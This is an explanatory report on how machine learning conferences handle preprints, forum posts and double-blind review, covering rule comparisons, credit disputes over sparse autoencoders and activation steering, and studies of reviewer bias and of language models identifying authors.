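ACL abandoned the anonymity period in February 2024, after a community discussion and a survey. Critics had argued that it hurt early-career researchers most, since they needed people to see their work and had more to lose if somebody else published a similar result first. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for most ACL conferences, announced that authors could post and discuss preprints under their own names at any time. It promised to favour reviewers who didn't know who the authors were, and warned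 that such reviewers would be harder to recruit for widely shared papers. ACL's conferences also planned awards for work that its authors had not publicised.

### What happened after ACL dropped the rule

Pranav, Storks and Lauscher studied the change two years later in *The Double Bind* (2026). They collected 46,923 papers published at ACL venues from 2019 to 2025 and checked whether each had been on arXiv before its submission deadline. They also surveyed 75 researchers, interviewed 14 people and analysed 1,923 reviews.

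The share of early preprints rose from 19.9% in 2023 to 39.3% in 2024 and 47.8% in 2025. The researchers sorted institutions into tiers by how many papers they published, a rough measure of prestige that also favours large institutions. In 2019 the top 50 institutions and those ranked below 250 had almost the same rate, a little under 8%. By 2025 the top group had reached 52.2% and the bottom group 35.8%. Early preprints were already spreading before the repeal, so the repeal can't explain the whole increase, but the rate nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024.

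Survey respondents seem to have thought that preprints were unfair in general but had little effect on their own papers. About 76% agreed that public preprints help authors at well-resourced institutions more than other authors, while 47% thought that preprinting made no difference to the reviews of their own papers. The paper gives two figures for the share who thought preprinting affected acceptance, 20% in the main text and 37% in an appendix, so that result is hard to use.

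About 56% of respondents promoted their work only after acceptance, 21% never actively promoted it, and 17% started before submission. Early promotion was more common in a group of research areas that included safety and alignment (22%) than in areas such as machine translation and low-resource languages (7%). But there were only 75 respondents, so those last two percentages represent a handful of people, and the first group also included researchers who don't work on safety.

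Most interviewees were indifferent to the repeal or supported it. A graduate student at a top institution pointed out that well-resourced groups could get around the old rule by finishing their papers a month early. Another, at a less prominent institution, thought the rule had reinforced "academic isolation", because researchers there need visibility to find collaborators. But several participants opposed preprinting, and one argued that "anonymity is what protects underrepresented people".

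The reviews support that last view more than the paper's conclusion does. Reviewers scored papers from 1 to 5. Papers from the top 50 institutions averaged 3.47 when reviewers said they knew who the authors were and 3.21 when they didn't, a difference of a bit under half a standard deviation. Papers from lower-ranked institutions had no significant gain, so recognition seemed to help the authors who already had the most prestige.

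Papers from the top institutions also scored higher when a preprint was available (3.25 against 3.05), which Pranav and colleagues present as an advantage for those institutions. The middle tier had a slightly larger gap (3.32 against 3.08), although it was not statistically significant. The evidence that preprints help only the top institutions is therefore weaker than the evidence about known authors.

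The data included only accepted papers, whose authors and reviewers had agreed to share the reviews. The researchers say this controls for quality because every paper was good enough to be accepted. It does so only partly, because some accepted papers are much better than others, and confident authors may be more likely to post their best work early. The scores therefore don't show that recognition or preprints caused the difference.

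Pranav and colleagues found "no evidence" that the anonymity period protected underrepresented researchers, and recommended working on better reviews and cheaper conferences instead. But they didn't compare review scores under the old rule with scores after the repeal, so their case that the rule failed depends heavily on the survey and interviews. They also accept that anonymity reduced some of the advantages of well-resourced groups. If reviewers favour prestigious authors they recognise, a rule that kept more authors unrecognised could have helped, even if it did junior researchers too much harm in other ways.

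### Do conferences enforce these rules?

NeurIPS desk-rejects papers that violate its double-blind policy, so it could presumably do the same over advertising it considers aggressive. At ICML, the program chairs, the integrity chair or an oversight committee investigate suspected misconduct, and they can reject a paper or impose other sanctions. ICML also records the names of people it finds in violation and may share those names with other conferences that ask.

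It is much harder to tell how often organisers use these powers. The ICML and CVPR rules don't cite any case in which organisers rejected a paper because of a forum post, blog or social media thread. CVPR comes closest to describing enforcement. In its 2022 guidelines, it complained that some authors had posted about their submissions on Twitter, even showing the title or a snapshot of the paper, but it didn't report any penalty. The 2026 guidelines say that posting notes about planned submissions could lead to desk rejection, and that program chairs have asked authors to stop, apparently as a first step.

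CVPR does not tell reviewers or area chairs to look for violations, but its program chairs act on those they learn about. A team's risk of getting into trouble may therefore depend on whether somebody complains as well as on what it posted. A popular forum post is easier to report because more people see it, and its popularity might also annoy a rival.

Conferences rarely explain desk rejections in public. NeurIPS and ICML don't publish rejected papers unless the authors opt in, and a team whose paper was rejected for too much promotion would have little reason to announce it. The shortage of public cases is therefore only weak evidence that the organisers are lenient. Authors planning a large publicity campaign during a NeurIPS review would do better to ask the program chairs first.

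## Does an earlier forum post count as prior work?

An earlier forum post can count, although none of the three conferences mentions blogs or forums in its rules on prior work. On a plain reading, ICML would treat a sufficiently old post as prior work, and NeurIPS probably would too. ICLR does not require authors to compare their paper with a forum post. The conferences accept that a submission may already be public, but a reviewer who finds the authors' own post may not realise that the same people wrote the paper.

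### When a reviewer finds the authors' own post

A reviewer can find the post without breaking any rule. ICML tells reviewers not to search for the papers they are reviewing, but it accepts that a literature search on the topic may turn up a version that names its authors. It asks reviewers to read the paper at least once before searching the literature. A reviewer of the paper by Moreau, Tanaka and Weiss, the team in the invented example, might look up work on refusals in language models, find the April post and conclude that Moreau's group had beaten the anonymous team to the result.

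That mistake could get the paper rejected. Reviewers at NeurIPS and ICML score originality from 1 to 4, and both conferences give "a paper with well-known results" as an example of a strong reject.

NeurIPS bans identifying information from author responses, so the team can't reply that it wrote the post. If the reviewer only says that the result is already known, the team can ask for a reference, because NeurIPS tells reviewers to provide references when they say a paper lacks novelty. If the reviewer names the post, the team can point out that it is dated 14 April. NeurIPS generally treats papers that appeared online after 1 March 2026 as contemporaneous work and will not reject a submission based on a comparison with them. The post should fall under this rule whoever wrote it.

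The team could also stress that the paper adds the control experiment and the second model. On its own, this reply is weaker, because the team would seem to concede that the main finding belongs to somebody else. The team must not describe the post as independent work by another group, because that would be a lie, and ICML explicitly lists knowingly inaccurate statements as fraud.

An older post is harder to defend. If the team had posted in January 2026, the date would no longer help at NeurIPS. The team would have to invoke the rule that a public version of a paper doesn't count against it, which amounts to saying that the post is theirs.

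In that situation the authors should send a private comment to the area chair who oversees the paper's reviews, which all three conferences allow through OpenReview. They could write that a reviewer's objection rests on a public post, and ask the area chair to check with the program chairs whether the preprint policy applies. The area chair would probably guess why the authors were asking, but the reviewers would not see the message. Stating outright who wrote the post would be risky, because the NeurIPS ban on identifying information has no stated exception for area chairs. The organisers already have the authors' names and can compare them with those on the post.

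Area chairs can correct the reviewer's mistake. NeurIPS expects them to know the papers themselves, and they can overrule even unanimous reviewers if they justify the decision as thoroughly as a full review would. They must also tell the authors if they relied on information outside the written reviews. But they write a first summary before the authors can respond, so that summary may already contain the mistake when the authors see the reviews.

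A reviewer who recognises the graphs from the post might suspect plagiarism instead. NeurIPS gives extra scrutiny to submissions that closely resemble contemporaneous work, to catch plagiarism and missing credit, and the team's paper would closely resemble its own post. An accusation of plagiarism sounds worse than a low originality score but is probably easier to resolve, since NeurIPS notifies the authors and considers their answer before deciding. Resolving it would take longer if the team had posted under a pseudonym, because the username might not match anyone on the author list.

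ICLR advises reviewers to ignore any version of the paper they see on arXiv. The same advice makes sense for a forum post, but it only helps if the reviewer realises that the post is a version of the paper.

### When somebody else wrote the post

A group that submits a similar result worries instead about whether reviewers will expect it to have known about Moreau's post. Each conference has a rule about recent work, and the table uses the one in the ICLR 2026 reviewer guide.

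| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 | ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work counts as recent if | It appeared online after 1 March 2026, about nine weeks before the deadline | It became public less than two months before the deadline | A peer-reviewed venue published it within two months of the deadline |
| What authors owe to recent work | Citation and discussion, plus experimental comparisons where feasible | Nothing, though discussion is welcome | No comparison, though ICLR strongly encourages citation |
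| Older papers that are only on arXiv | Prior work | Prior work | Same as for recent work |
| Work that influenced the submission | Authors must cite it, whatever its date | Authors must cite it if the influence was significant | ICLR strongly encourages authors to cite related work they know of |
| Mention of blogs or forums | None | None | None |

In 2025, NeurIPS told authors it did not expect them to compare their work with papers that appeared after 1 March. For 2026 it kept the cut-off date but expects authors to discuss such papers and, as far as feasible, run comparisons. It still won't reject a submission on the basis of those comparisons, so a group that overlooks a recent paper has some protection.

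It is less clear whether a forum post is a "paper" for this purpose. NeurIPS mentions personal websites and social media in its preprint policy, but only arXiv, conferences and journals in its rule on contemporaneous work. A full write-up with methods and graphs differs from a paper only in format, while a 500-word sketch of an idea is much easier to dismiss. The publication date is also unclear if a team posts on a forum in February, before the cut-off, and uploads a paper to arXiv in April, after it. NeurIPS lets the area chair decide the date, so two area chairs could reasonably reach different answers.

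ICML's rule fits forum posts better because it covers "works that have been made public". ICLR's rule also covers forum posts, without naming them. ICLR excuses authors for not knowing about papers outside peer-reviewed proceedings and journals, and it tells reviewers they cannot reject a submission for lacking a comparison with such work. An old post could still count against a submission there, because ICLR also asks reviewers whether the submission contributes new knowledge, and a reviewer who remembers a two-year-old post with the same finding might answer no.

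The same post can therefore have a different status at each conference. If a rival group submits to NeurIPS in May, Moreau's April post is contemporaneous work. If the group waits for ICLR in the autumn, it doesn't have to compare its results with the post. By ICML's deadline in January 2027, the post will be nine months old and will count as prior work. This assumes that ICLR and ICML keep their 2026 rules.

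The group loses most of this protection if it read the post and used it. At NeurIPS, any paper that influenced a submission is prior work, even if it appeared the day before the deadline. ICML requires authors to cite other people's work if they have used it, which is broad enough to include a forum post. But influence is hard to prove. A comment from one of the rivals under the post in April would be good evidence, but most readers don't comment.

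A missing citation shouldn't by itself be a reason to reject a paper. ICML asks reviewers to consider whether including the missing work would change the paper's conclusions, and says some omissions are minor and easy to fix.

### What a dated post proves

A forum post has a public date, so it is good evidence that its authors had made a claim by then. It can't show that nobody else had the idea earlier, and it is weak evidence that later researchers got the idea from the post. Authors can also edit a post after publishing it, so the date may not apply to everything on the page. arXiv is better here because it dates the revisions. Its page for a 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders, for instance, shows a first version from 15 September and a third from 4 October.

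Researchers also disagree about which date should count. In a 2023 argument on LessWrong, one machine learning researcher said the date that usually counts is the day a full-length paper first appears on arXiv. The researcher feared that if shorter write-ups counted, people would rush out snippets before doing careful science. ACL had the same worry about "flag planting" when it restricted preprints. The researcher added that conferences count only published papers as prior art. ICLR's current rule is close to that, but NeurIPS treats arXiv and published papers alike.

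Authors who want credit also need others to be able to cite them. *Citability of Lesswrong and the Alignment Forum*, a short post from January 2023, complained that neither site made this easy, while the mathematics site MathOverflow offered ready-made citations. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replied that generating citations would be simple but much less useful unless Google Scholar also indexed the posts. The pseudonymous writer Gwern thought indexing would be simple too, having got a personal website into Google Scholar by adding a few lines of metadata to each page.

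Yalvacer raised the complaint again in a later thread, *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform*, arguing that policy reports largely ignored research on the forums partly because there was no citation tool. One commenter offered to review and accept the code if somebody wrote it. Another pointed out that it would be awkward to cite authors who go by usernames. Usernames also make it harder to claim priority, since a hiring committee can't easily credit a pseudonym.

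A researcher can write a citation to a forum post by hand, but it is harder to say what kind of source the post is. When a student asked how to justify citing LessWrong in a dissertation, one answer in *How to cite LessWrong as an academic source* compared different posts to different kinds of source, such as news reports, textbook chapters and academic papers without peer review.

Putting the work on arXiv avoids much of this trouble. In August 2022 a LessWrong post urged alignment researchers to do this with their more substantial posts, because arXiv papers appear in Google Scholar and collect citations. The post also suggested, less confidently, that arXiv would establish a contribution more firmly, since someone might otherwise build a little on a forum post and claim the whole idea. One commenter had turned a forum post into an arXiv paper on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure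 to stop being useful once people aim for it. That paper already had more than 50 citations.

But arXiv doesn't accept everything. First-time authors may need an endorsement from an established author, and moderators can reject a submission without explaining why. One researcher reported that arXiv rejected a well-regarded interpretability post twice, first as a printed web page and then after somebody had typeset it. Another commenter thought work that took less than about 300 hours probably didn't belong on arXiv. By that standard, many useful forum results would never get an arXiv date.

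### Sparse autoencoders

The history of sparse autoencoders shows that a forum post can get lasting credit. Many interpretability researchers think that neural networks represent more concepts, or "features", than they have neurons, by overlapping the features. They call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network meant to separate the features. It is trained to reconstruct the first network's internal activity using only a few features at a time.

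In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, on their work at the AI safety company Conjecture. They made artificial data with known true features and found a very simple autoencoder could recover them. The method worked less well on real language models. The team later posted *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, a set of slides that it called "very small and scrappy".

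Other researchers then checked the work. A forum replication, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, reproduced the results on artificial data and released code because the original code was proprietary. It also mentioned replications by Adam Shai and by Trenton Bricken of the AI company Anthropic, who had commented on the interim report before it came out.

The later conference paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), applied the method to real language models. Sharkey was one of its five authors. They posted it on arXiv in September 2023 and also presented it at a NeurIPS workshop. ICLR published it in 2024, with the authors in a different order, as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).

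The interim report didn't stop ICLR from accepting the paper, but the acceptance doesn't show whether any reviewer knew about the report or raised it. This is also an easy case, because the report tested the method mainly on artificial data and the paper was about real language models. The report therefore looks more like earlier work than an early version of the paper, and authors in that position can cite their post in the third person.

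*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) still credits the report, citing it as "Sharkey et al., 2022" alongside the paper by Cunningham and colleagues and a 2023 paper from Bricken's team at Anthropic. Bricken's team also acknowledged interim reports that had investigated the approach independently. But the two groups were already in contact, and the team might not have credited an unknown author whose post nobody at Anthropic had read.

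### Activation steering

Activation steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by altering its internal activity while it runs, caused an argument about credit within days. Researchers feed the model two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". They add the difference, called a steering vector, to the model's activations while it processes a new prompt, and its output shifts towards love.

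Alex Turner and colleagues published the method on LessWrong on 13 May 2023 as *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector*. The post drew a lot of attention, with 439 points and 98 comments listed on LessWrong's *Activation Engineering* page. Some commenters discussed whether the idea was new.

A machine learning researcher asked for a more thorough discussion of related work. The main example was a December 2022 paper, co-written by Ludwig Schmidt, on "task arithmetic", a method that adds and subtracts differences between a model's weights before and after further training. The post mentioned the paper only in a footnote. The researcher worried that many forum readers had never seen this kind of arithmetic and would think the post more original than it was. A second researcher went further and argued that Turner's team had adapted well-explored ideas to a new use. This researcher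 thought it mattered little whether a method changed weights or activations, or whether it learned a direction or found it by averaging.

Turner's team replied that the methods were very different. Task arithmetic requires further training, whereas a steering vector needs only a couple of runs of the model. Another commenter thought steering therefore took far less compute, and pointed out that people had been adding and subtracting the weights of image generators before the task arithmetic paper came out. The team also said the post cited 14 related papers. The first critic admitted overlooking most of them because of confusing formatting. A LessWrong moderator thought the original discussion was adequate for a forum post, and that comments were a good place for readers to add missing references.

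The team was right that its method differed from task arithmetic, but a footnote was a poor place for the closest comparison. The team moved its references out of the footnotes and added a paragraph on task arithmetic. One of the authors told the second critic that the feedback would probably improve the coming paper. A commenter who had defended the method also agreed that a peer reviewer could reasonably ask for an experiment comparing the two methods.

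The argument in this exchange was about how much of the idea was new, which the date of the post could not settle. Nobody questioned that date or accused the team of copying. Under current NeurIPS or ICML rules, the task arithmetic paper would have been too old to count as recent work for anyone submitting that summer.

The team put a paper on arXiv in August 2023 and announced on LessWrong, in *ActAdd*, that it had written up the forum work as a full paper with "a few systematic tests". The original forum post was therefore an early version of the paper, unlike the sparse autoencoder report. In a later revision of *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) claimed a narrower contribution. They credited past work with learning steering vectors by optimisation, and presented their own advance as computing the vectors directly from pairs of prompts.

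Gavin Leech, who co-wrote *Activation Addition* with Turner and colleagues, lists it as a preprint and links to an ICLR submission page. Leech's page on the paper describes the ICLR 2025 version as an expanded paper with a new title, an additional author and experiments mainly on a newer model.

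## Do reviewers find out who wrote a posted paper, and does it change their decisions?

Reviewers can often find out who wrote a posted paper, and a sizeable minority seem to do so. Experiments suggest that reviewers who see authors' names are more generous to prestigious authors. It is less clear that posting a paper changes its chances of acceptance, because well-known authors post early more often, and authors with strong papers probably do too. Nobody appears to have studied forum posts specifically.

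### How can a reviewer learn the authors' names?

In the invented example, a reviewer of the paper by Moreau, Tanaka and Weiss might have read their April post weeks before the paper arrived. A reviewer who missed the post could search for the paper's title online. Someone who follows interpretability closely might guess who wrote the paper from its topic, methods and citations alone.

At ICLR, a reader could also reveal who the authors are by linking to the post in a public comment. Reviewers have already submitted their first reviews by then, but the link could still influence the discussion, any changes to the scores and the final decision.

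Reviewers seem to guess who wrote a paper mostly from the work itself. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017) covers three software conferences that asked reviewers to guess who had written the papers they reviewed. At one of them, reviewers gave the topic as their reason 75 times and obvious giveaways, such as a reference to the authors' earlier work or code, 31 times. In 21 cases they had reviewed or read a draft, and in three they had seen a talk. Taking a draft offline would not have prevented most of these guesses.

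According to the summary in *To ArXiv or not to ArXiv* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022), 14% to 30% of reviews contained a guess about who wrote the paper, depending on the conference, and 72% to 85% of those named at least one author correctly. Reviewers therefore identified an author in 10% to 26% of all reviews. The true share could be higher, since some reviewers may have kept their guesses to themselves.

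Reviewers also make confident mistakes. The chairs of these conferences repeatedly heard committee members say they had been sure a colleague wrote a paper and then learned they were wrong. A wrong guess could still affect a review, because the paper would benefit or suffer from someone else's reputation.

A leak can also identify many authors at once, including some who never posted their work. ICLR (2026) reported that a malicious user exploited OpenReview's programming interface during the discussion period for its 2026 conference and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. The leak covered more than 10,000 submissions, about 45% of the conference, according to *ECHO* (2026). The organisers soon received reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion, and reviewers felt pressure to change their scores.

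### What should a reviewer who recognises a paper do?

NeurIPS tells reviewers not to try to find out who wrote their assigned papers, for example by searching arXiv, and calls doing so an active violation of the double-blind policy. Coming across a preprint by accident is not a conflict of interest, so a reviewer who happened to read Moreau's post in April can still review the paper.

NeurIPS says little else about how such a reviewer should behave, but its rule against mentioning a workshop version in a review makes sense for forum posts too. The NeurIPS review form has no question about whether the reviewer knows who the authors are, so area chairs can't easily tell which reviews were really blind.

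Some reviewers should step aside. NeurIPS lets people declare a personal conflict that isn't on its standard list if it would make the review significantly less fair, and they can keep the declaration off their public profile. Someone who argued bitterly with Moreau in the comments could do this.

Rejected ICLR papers cause a similar problem when their authors resubmit them elsewhere. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to look for earlier reviews, but it accepts that some will already have read them.

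### How many reviewers search for a paper or have already seen it?

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed reviewers at ICML 2021 and at EC 2021, a smaller conference on economics and computation. They kept the survey anonymous because reviewers might not want to admit to breaking the double-blind process. They asked whether reviewers had searched online for any of their assigned papers, not counting papers found by accident while looking for related work. At ICML, 269 of the 753 respondents (36%) said they had, as did 41 of 97 (42%) at EC.

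However, only 16% of ICML's reviewers responded. If none of the others had searched, under 6% of all reviewers would have done so. The researchers thought the survey was more likely to give an underestimate, because reviewers who had searched might be reluctant to respond and those who had already seen a paper had less reason to search.

The survey also asked reviewers about all their assigned papers together. A reviewer who looked up one paper counted the same as one who looked up every paper, so the chance that a particular reviewer searches for a particular paper is lower than 36%. Neither conference had a clear policy on searching at the time. The current bans at NeurIPS and ICML may have reduced searching, or just made reviewers less willing to admit to it.

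Rastogi and colleagues suggested that conferences could require authors to use a different title and a reworded abstract for the anonymous version. Reviewers who searched for the paper would then be less likely to find the public version, or would at least have some doubt about whether it was the same paper.

The researchers separately asked reviewers whether they had seen particular papers outside reviewing, for example on arXiv, on social media or at a seminar. When the paper was on arXiv, ICML reviewers had seen it in 635 of 7,594 cases (8.4%) and EC reviewers in 92 of 449 (20.5%). The researchers think the rate was higher at EC because its community is smaller and more tight-knit. The comparison isn't exact, because ICML reviewers had to answer for each paper they were reviewing, while EC's survey was optional and asked reviewers about papers they had not been assigned.

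An institution's prestige made only a small difference to how many reviewers had seen its papers. At ICML, reviewers had seen 10.9% of the preprints they were asked about from top-ten institutions and 7.2% of those from other institutions. The gap at EC was about as large, 21.9% against 18.3%, but the relationship between rank and visibility was statistically significant only at ICML.

ICML reviewers were about as likely to have seen a preprint whether it was posted early or late. They had seen 8.1% of those posted in the month before the deadline and 8.6% of those posted earlier. An anonymity period like ACL's would therefore have done little to keep reviewers from seeing preprints if authors had responded by posting just before it began.

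### Illustration: how the chances add up in a small field

A paper usually has several reviewers, so the chance that at least one has seen it posted is higher than the chance for any one of them. Suppose each of *n* reviewers has the same chance *p* of having seen it, independently of the others. The chance that none has seen it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one has is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

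| Chance that each person has seen it | Source of the figure | At least one of three people | At least one of four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4% | Preprints at ICML 2021 | 23% | 29% |
| 20.5% | Preprints at EC 2021 | 50% | 60% |
| 40% | Invented, for a popular post in a very small field | 78% | 87% |

The fourth person could be the area chair, who also reads the paper and has more influence over the decision than any single reviewer.

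The calculation treats every post as equally well known, which exaggerates the risk for a typical post. Suppose reviewers have seen none of the posts in one half, and each reviewer has a 41% chance of having seen any given post in the other, popular half. The average is still 20.5%, but the chance that at least one of three reviewers has seen a randomly chosen post falls from 50% to 40%. For a post in the popular half, it is 79%. Moreau's post was popular, so the team should probably assume it is one of the better-known ones.

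A reviewer who has seen a paper may also not remember who wrote it. Someone who skimmed the post in April might recognise the graphs in June but not know whose they were.

### Do names change reviewers' scores?

The most direct way to test whether authors' names change reviewers' decisions is to show the names to some reviewers and hide them from others. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, describe such an experiment at a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the reviewers into two equal groups, and only one group could see the authors' names and affiliations. They assigned each of the 500 papers to two reviewers from each group, although 47 papers received only three reviews.

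The researchers estimated each paper's quality from the blind reviewers' scores, then checked whether reviewers who saw the names favoured some authors more than that quality would predict. The odds of a positive review were 1.63 times as high for papers with a famous author, 1.58 times as high for papers from a top university and 2.10 times as high for papers from a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook).

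If a paper has a 25% chance of a positive review (odds of one to three), multiplying those odds by 1.63 raises the chance to 35%, and multiplying them by 2.10 raises it to 41%. The estimates are imprecise, though. For famous authors, the data are consistent with a multiplier anywhere from 1.05, which would hardly matter, to about 2.5.

Reviewers who saw authors' names also bid to review 22% fewer papers, and their bids modestly favoured papers from top universities and companies. The average score was about the same in both groups, so names seem to have changed whom reviewers favoured without raising scores overall.

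The experiment ended before reviewers discussed the papers, so it doesn't show how many decisions the names would have changed. Tomkins and colleagues removed the names from the PDFs for both groups and showed them only in the reviewing system, which they thought might have made the effect look smaller than it was.

Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, identified a more serious problem with the statistics. The blind reviewers often disagreed with each other, so their scores were a noisy measure of quality. If top universities do submit better papers on average, these scores will miss some of the difference in quality, which the analysis may then wrongly attribute to the university's name. In simulations without any bias, the test could report bias more than half the time under plausible conditions, although its error rate was supposed to be 5%.

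Stelmakh and colleagues also objected that reviewers had chosen papers after seeing the authors' names. Those who reviewed a famous author's paper with the name showing may have been fans of that author's earlier work. This criticism makes the exact multipliers hard to trust, though Stelmakh and colleagues did not claim that the bias was absent.

A later experiment avoids most of these problems. Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, randomly assigned 245 reviewers to blind or non-blind review at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference. Each of the 657 submissions went to two blind and two non-blind reviewers, chosen at random. Because both groups scored the same submissions, Uchida could compare the score gaps between types of author in each group without first estimating how good each paper was.

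Non-blind reviewers scored papers by non-students almost a quarter of a standard deviation higher than papers by students. Blind review shrank that gap by more than 60% and the gap between top-20 institutions and the rest by about 30%. The effect on gender gaps was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

If the conference had used only the non-blind scores, there would have been a 12% gap in acceptance between non-students and students. Using only the blind scores would have nearly eliminated it. Blinding had a weaker effect on acceptance by institution, which would have been statistically significant only if the conference had been more selective.

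Reviewers didn't seem to need authors' names to recognize good work. Uchida collected citation counts five years later and found that blind scores predicted them about as well as non-blind scores did. The papers that each method would have accepted differed by no more than five citations on average.

Names could matter more at Cosyne than at NeurIPS, because Cosyne reviewers saw only a short description and a two-page summary, often of early work, and so had less to judge a submission on. The Cosyne study is still the best evidence that names affect scores, because Uchida randomised both the reviewers and their papers.

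Neither experiment measured the effect of a preprint or forum post. Every reviewer in the non-blind groups could see the authors' names, but a post reveals them only to reviewers who find it. If one of a paper's three reviewers recognises the authors, the effect on the paper's average score should be about a third as large as if all three did, unless that reviewer tells the others.

### Why doesn't a link between preprints and acceptance settle the question?

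Authors decide whether to post a preprint, so posted papers differ from the rest in other ways. Bharadhwaj, Turpin and colleagues (2020) compared about 5,000 submissions to ICLR 2019 and ICLR 2020. Among papers by the best-known authors, as measured by citations, those on arXiv before or during review were accepted more often than those that weren't. The pattern reversed for the least-known authors.

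This pattern would appear if reviewers looked up the authors and were swayed by their reputations. It was also clearest among the reviewers who knew least about a topic, perhaps because they relied more on reputation when they couldn't judge the work. But Bharadhwaj and colleagues stressed that their results were purely correlational.

Posted papers could do better for other reasons, even if no reviewer learned who wrote them. Well-known authors might post only their stronger papers. A team that finishes early has time to post a preprint and polish its submission, and comments on the preprint may improve the paper. A fashionable topic could also encourage authors to post quickly and make reviewers more enthusiastic.

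Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to remove some of these differences. They took 1,486 papers from ICLR 2018 to 2022 that were on arXiv before the review deadline, and matched each with a similar paper that wasn't. The matching covered 18 features, including topic, length, the authors' citations and the rank of their institutions. Without adjusting for quality, they found that papers posted early had an acceptance rate roughly 10 percentage points higher.

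But the early preprints also received more than twice as many citations over three years as their matched papers, which suggested that they were better in ways the 18 features had missed. To correct for quality, Elazar and colleagues measured how much more often early preprints became highly cited and subtracted that difference from the difference in acceptance.

After this correction, the estimated effect of early posting was below 4 percentage points in seven of nine versions of the analysis and not statistically significant in four of the nine. The two versions the researchers considered most reliable gave estimates of −2.6 and +2.2 points, neither significant.

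The correction works only if posting early doesn't itself bring a paper more citations over the same number of years. The researchers counted citations from each paper's first public appearance, so early preprints didn't get extra time. But posting early could still help a paper become the standard citation for an idea. The correction would then subtract too much and understate the effect on acceptance.

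Elazar and colleagues also found no significant difference between groups of authors. In one analysis that didn't correct for quality, early posting was associated with a gain of 2 points for the top ten institutions and 12 points for the rest. These estimates were too uncertain to show that less prestigious authors benefit more, but they don't suggest that preprints mainly help the elite.

The ICML 2021 data also show no sign that preprints let reviewers favour prestigious institutions. If they did, an institution's rank should matter more for papers already online. Rastogi and colleagues found that rank and acceptance were slightly less correlated for posted papers (0.11) than for the others (0.16).

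Two studies from 2026 suggest otherwise. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) compares ICLR 2026 submissions that were on arXiv before review with those that weren't. Ratings rose with the authors' reputation in both groups, but more steeply for the papers with preprints. The difference was mostly among borderline ratings, where a small advantage can decide whether a paper is accepted.

*Bias at the Borderline* (2026) compares ICLR papers that had received equal review scores. Less prestigious authors had a 3.4-point disadvantage when a preprint made them identifiable, but only a 0.2-point disadvantage when it didn't. This could have happened without anyone breaking a rule, since an area chair could have seen the preprint before the review began. There was no similar penalty by gender.

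According to the paper, this pattern is consistent with an effect of authors' identities but does not prove one. In its pre-registered tests of whether less prestigious authors had to meet a higher standard, every significant result on prestige went in the opposite direction. Comparing papers with equal scores also misses any bias that had already affected the scores.

There is good evidence that names can influence reviewers but only weak evidence that posting a preprint changes decisions. One would expect this if names matter somewhat and most reviewers haven't seen most preprints. A small effect could still matter to a team with a borderline paper.

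### Can language models identify the authors?

Software could often identify authors before chatbots became common. In *Cracking Double-Blind Review*, Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to recognise authors from a paper's text and the names in its bibliography. In tests with up to 2,000 possible authors, it attributed as many as 73% of papers correctly. The bibliography is probably a strong clue, because researchers tend to cite themselves.

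In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models only a paper's title, its abstract, and a list of five researchers. The list included the paper's last author and four people who worked on similar topics. The papers dated from 2024 and 2025, after the models' training data ended, and the models had no web access.

Qwen2.5-72B ranked the true author first among five candidates for 42% of papers, and Llama 3 70B did so for 40%. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Llama 3's accuracy fell to 37% when the candidates were more closely matched, and Qwen's rose to 69% when the other four candidates came from all kinds of fields. The models' accuracy therefore seems to have depended heavily on information about what each person works on.

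Twenty graduate researchers each judged five machine learning papers and did strangely badly. They ranked the true author first only 11% of the time, which is worse than chance, and were also worse than chance at placing the true author in their top two, three or four. The models did about twice as well as chance. This is a fairer comparison than Gloire and Mitra's description of the models as nearly four times as accurate as people, because the people did worse than random guessing.

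A reviewer has a harder task in practice, because nobody gives them a shortlist certain to include the right name. When Gloire and Mitra let models name authors freely in early trials, the answers were too inconsistent to analyse. But these were fairly small, older models that saw only the abstract. A newer model with web access might be able to find Moreau's post by searching for the result, without recognising anything about the authors.

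Newer models can sometimes identify a writer from their prose. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 could identify Piper from unpublished writing, including text from high school. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) puts the snippets at about 150 words. A Semafor journalist got the same result with part of a 2019 book. Other models did worse, and Claude couldn't identify people who had never published under their real names.

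Models may also be able to identify writers less well known than Piper. The blogger behind *claude knows who you are*, a self-described "one of the most minor Internet personalities", repeated the test successfully with several pieces of writing. These are anecdotes, and people whose tests failed had less reason to write about them. A conference paper should also be harder to attribute than a personal essay, because it usually has several authors and follows a standard format. Still, researchers who have written on LessWrong for years have given models a lot of text under their names to learn from.

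Reviewers who asked a chatbot who wrote a submission would break the NeurIPS ban on trying to identify authors. They would usually break its confidentiality rules too, because reviewers may not share submissions with language models that NeurIPS hasn't approved. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS planned an experiment that let reviewers use an approved model on some of their papers, but they still weren't allowed to look for the authors. The ban would be hard to enforce, since a reviewer could use a personal account and never mention it.

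Posting under a pseudonym may not protect authors for long. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers took online profiles of known people and removed direct identifiers, such as usernames and links to code, but left in details such as interests and institutions. Language model agents then identified some of the people by searching the web. A LessWrong user who has mentioned an employer, a city and a research topic in different comments may be just as easy to find.

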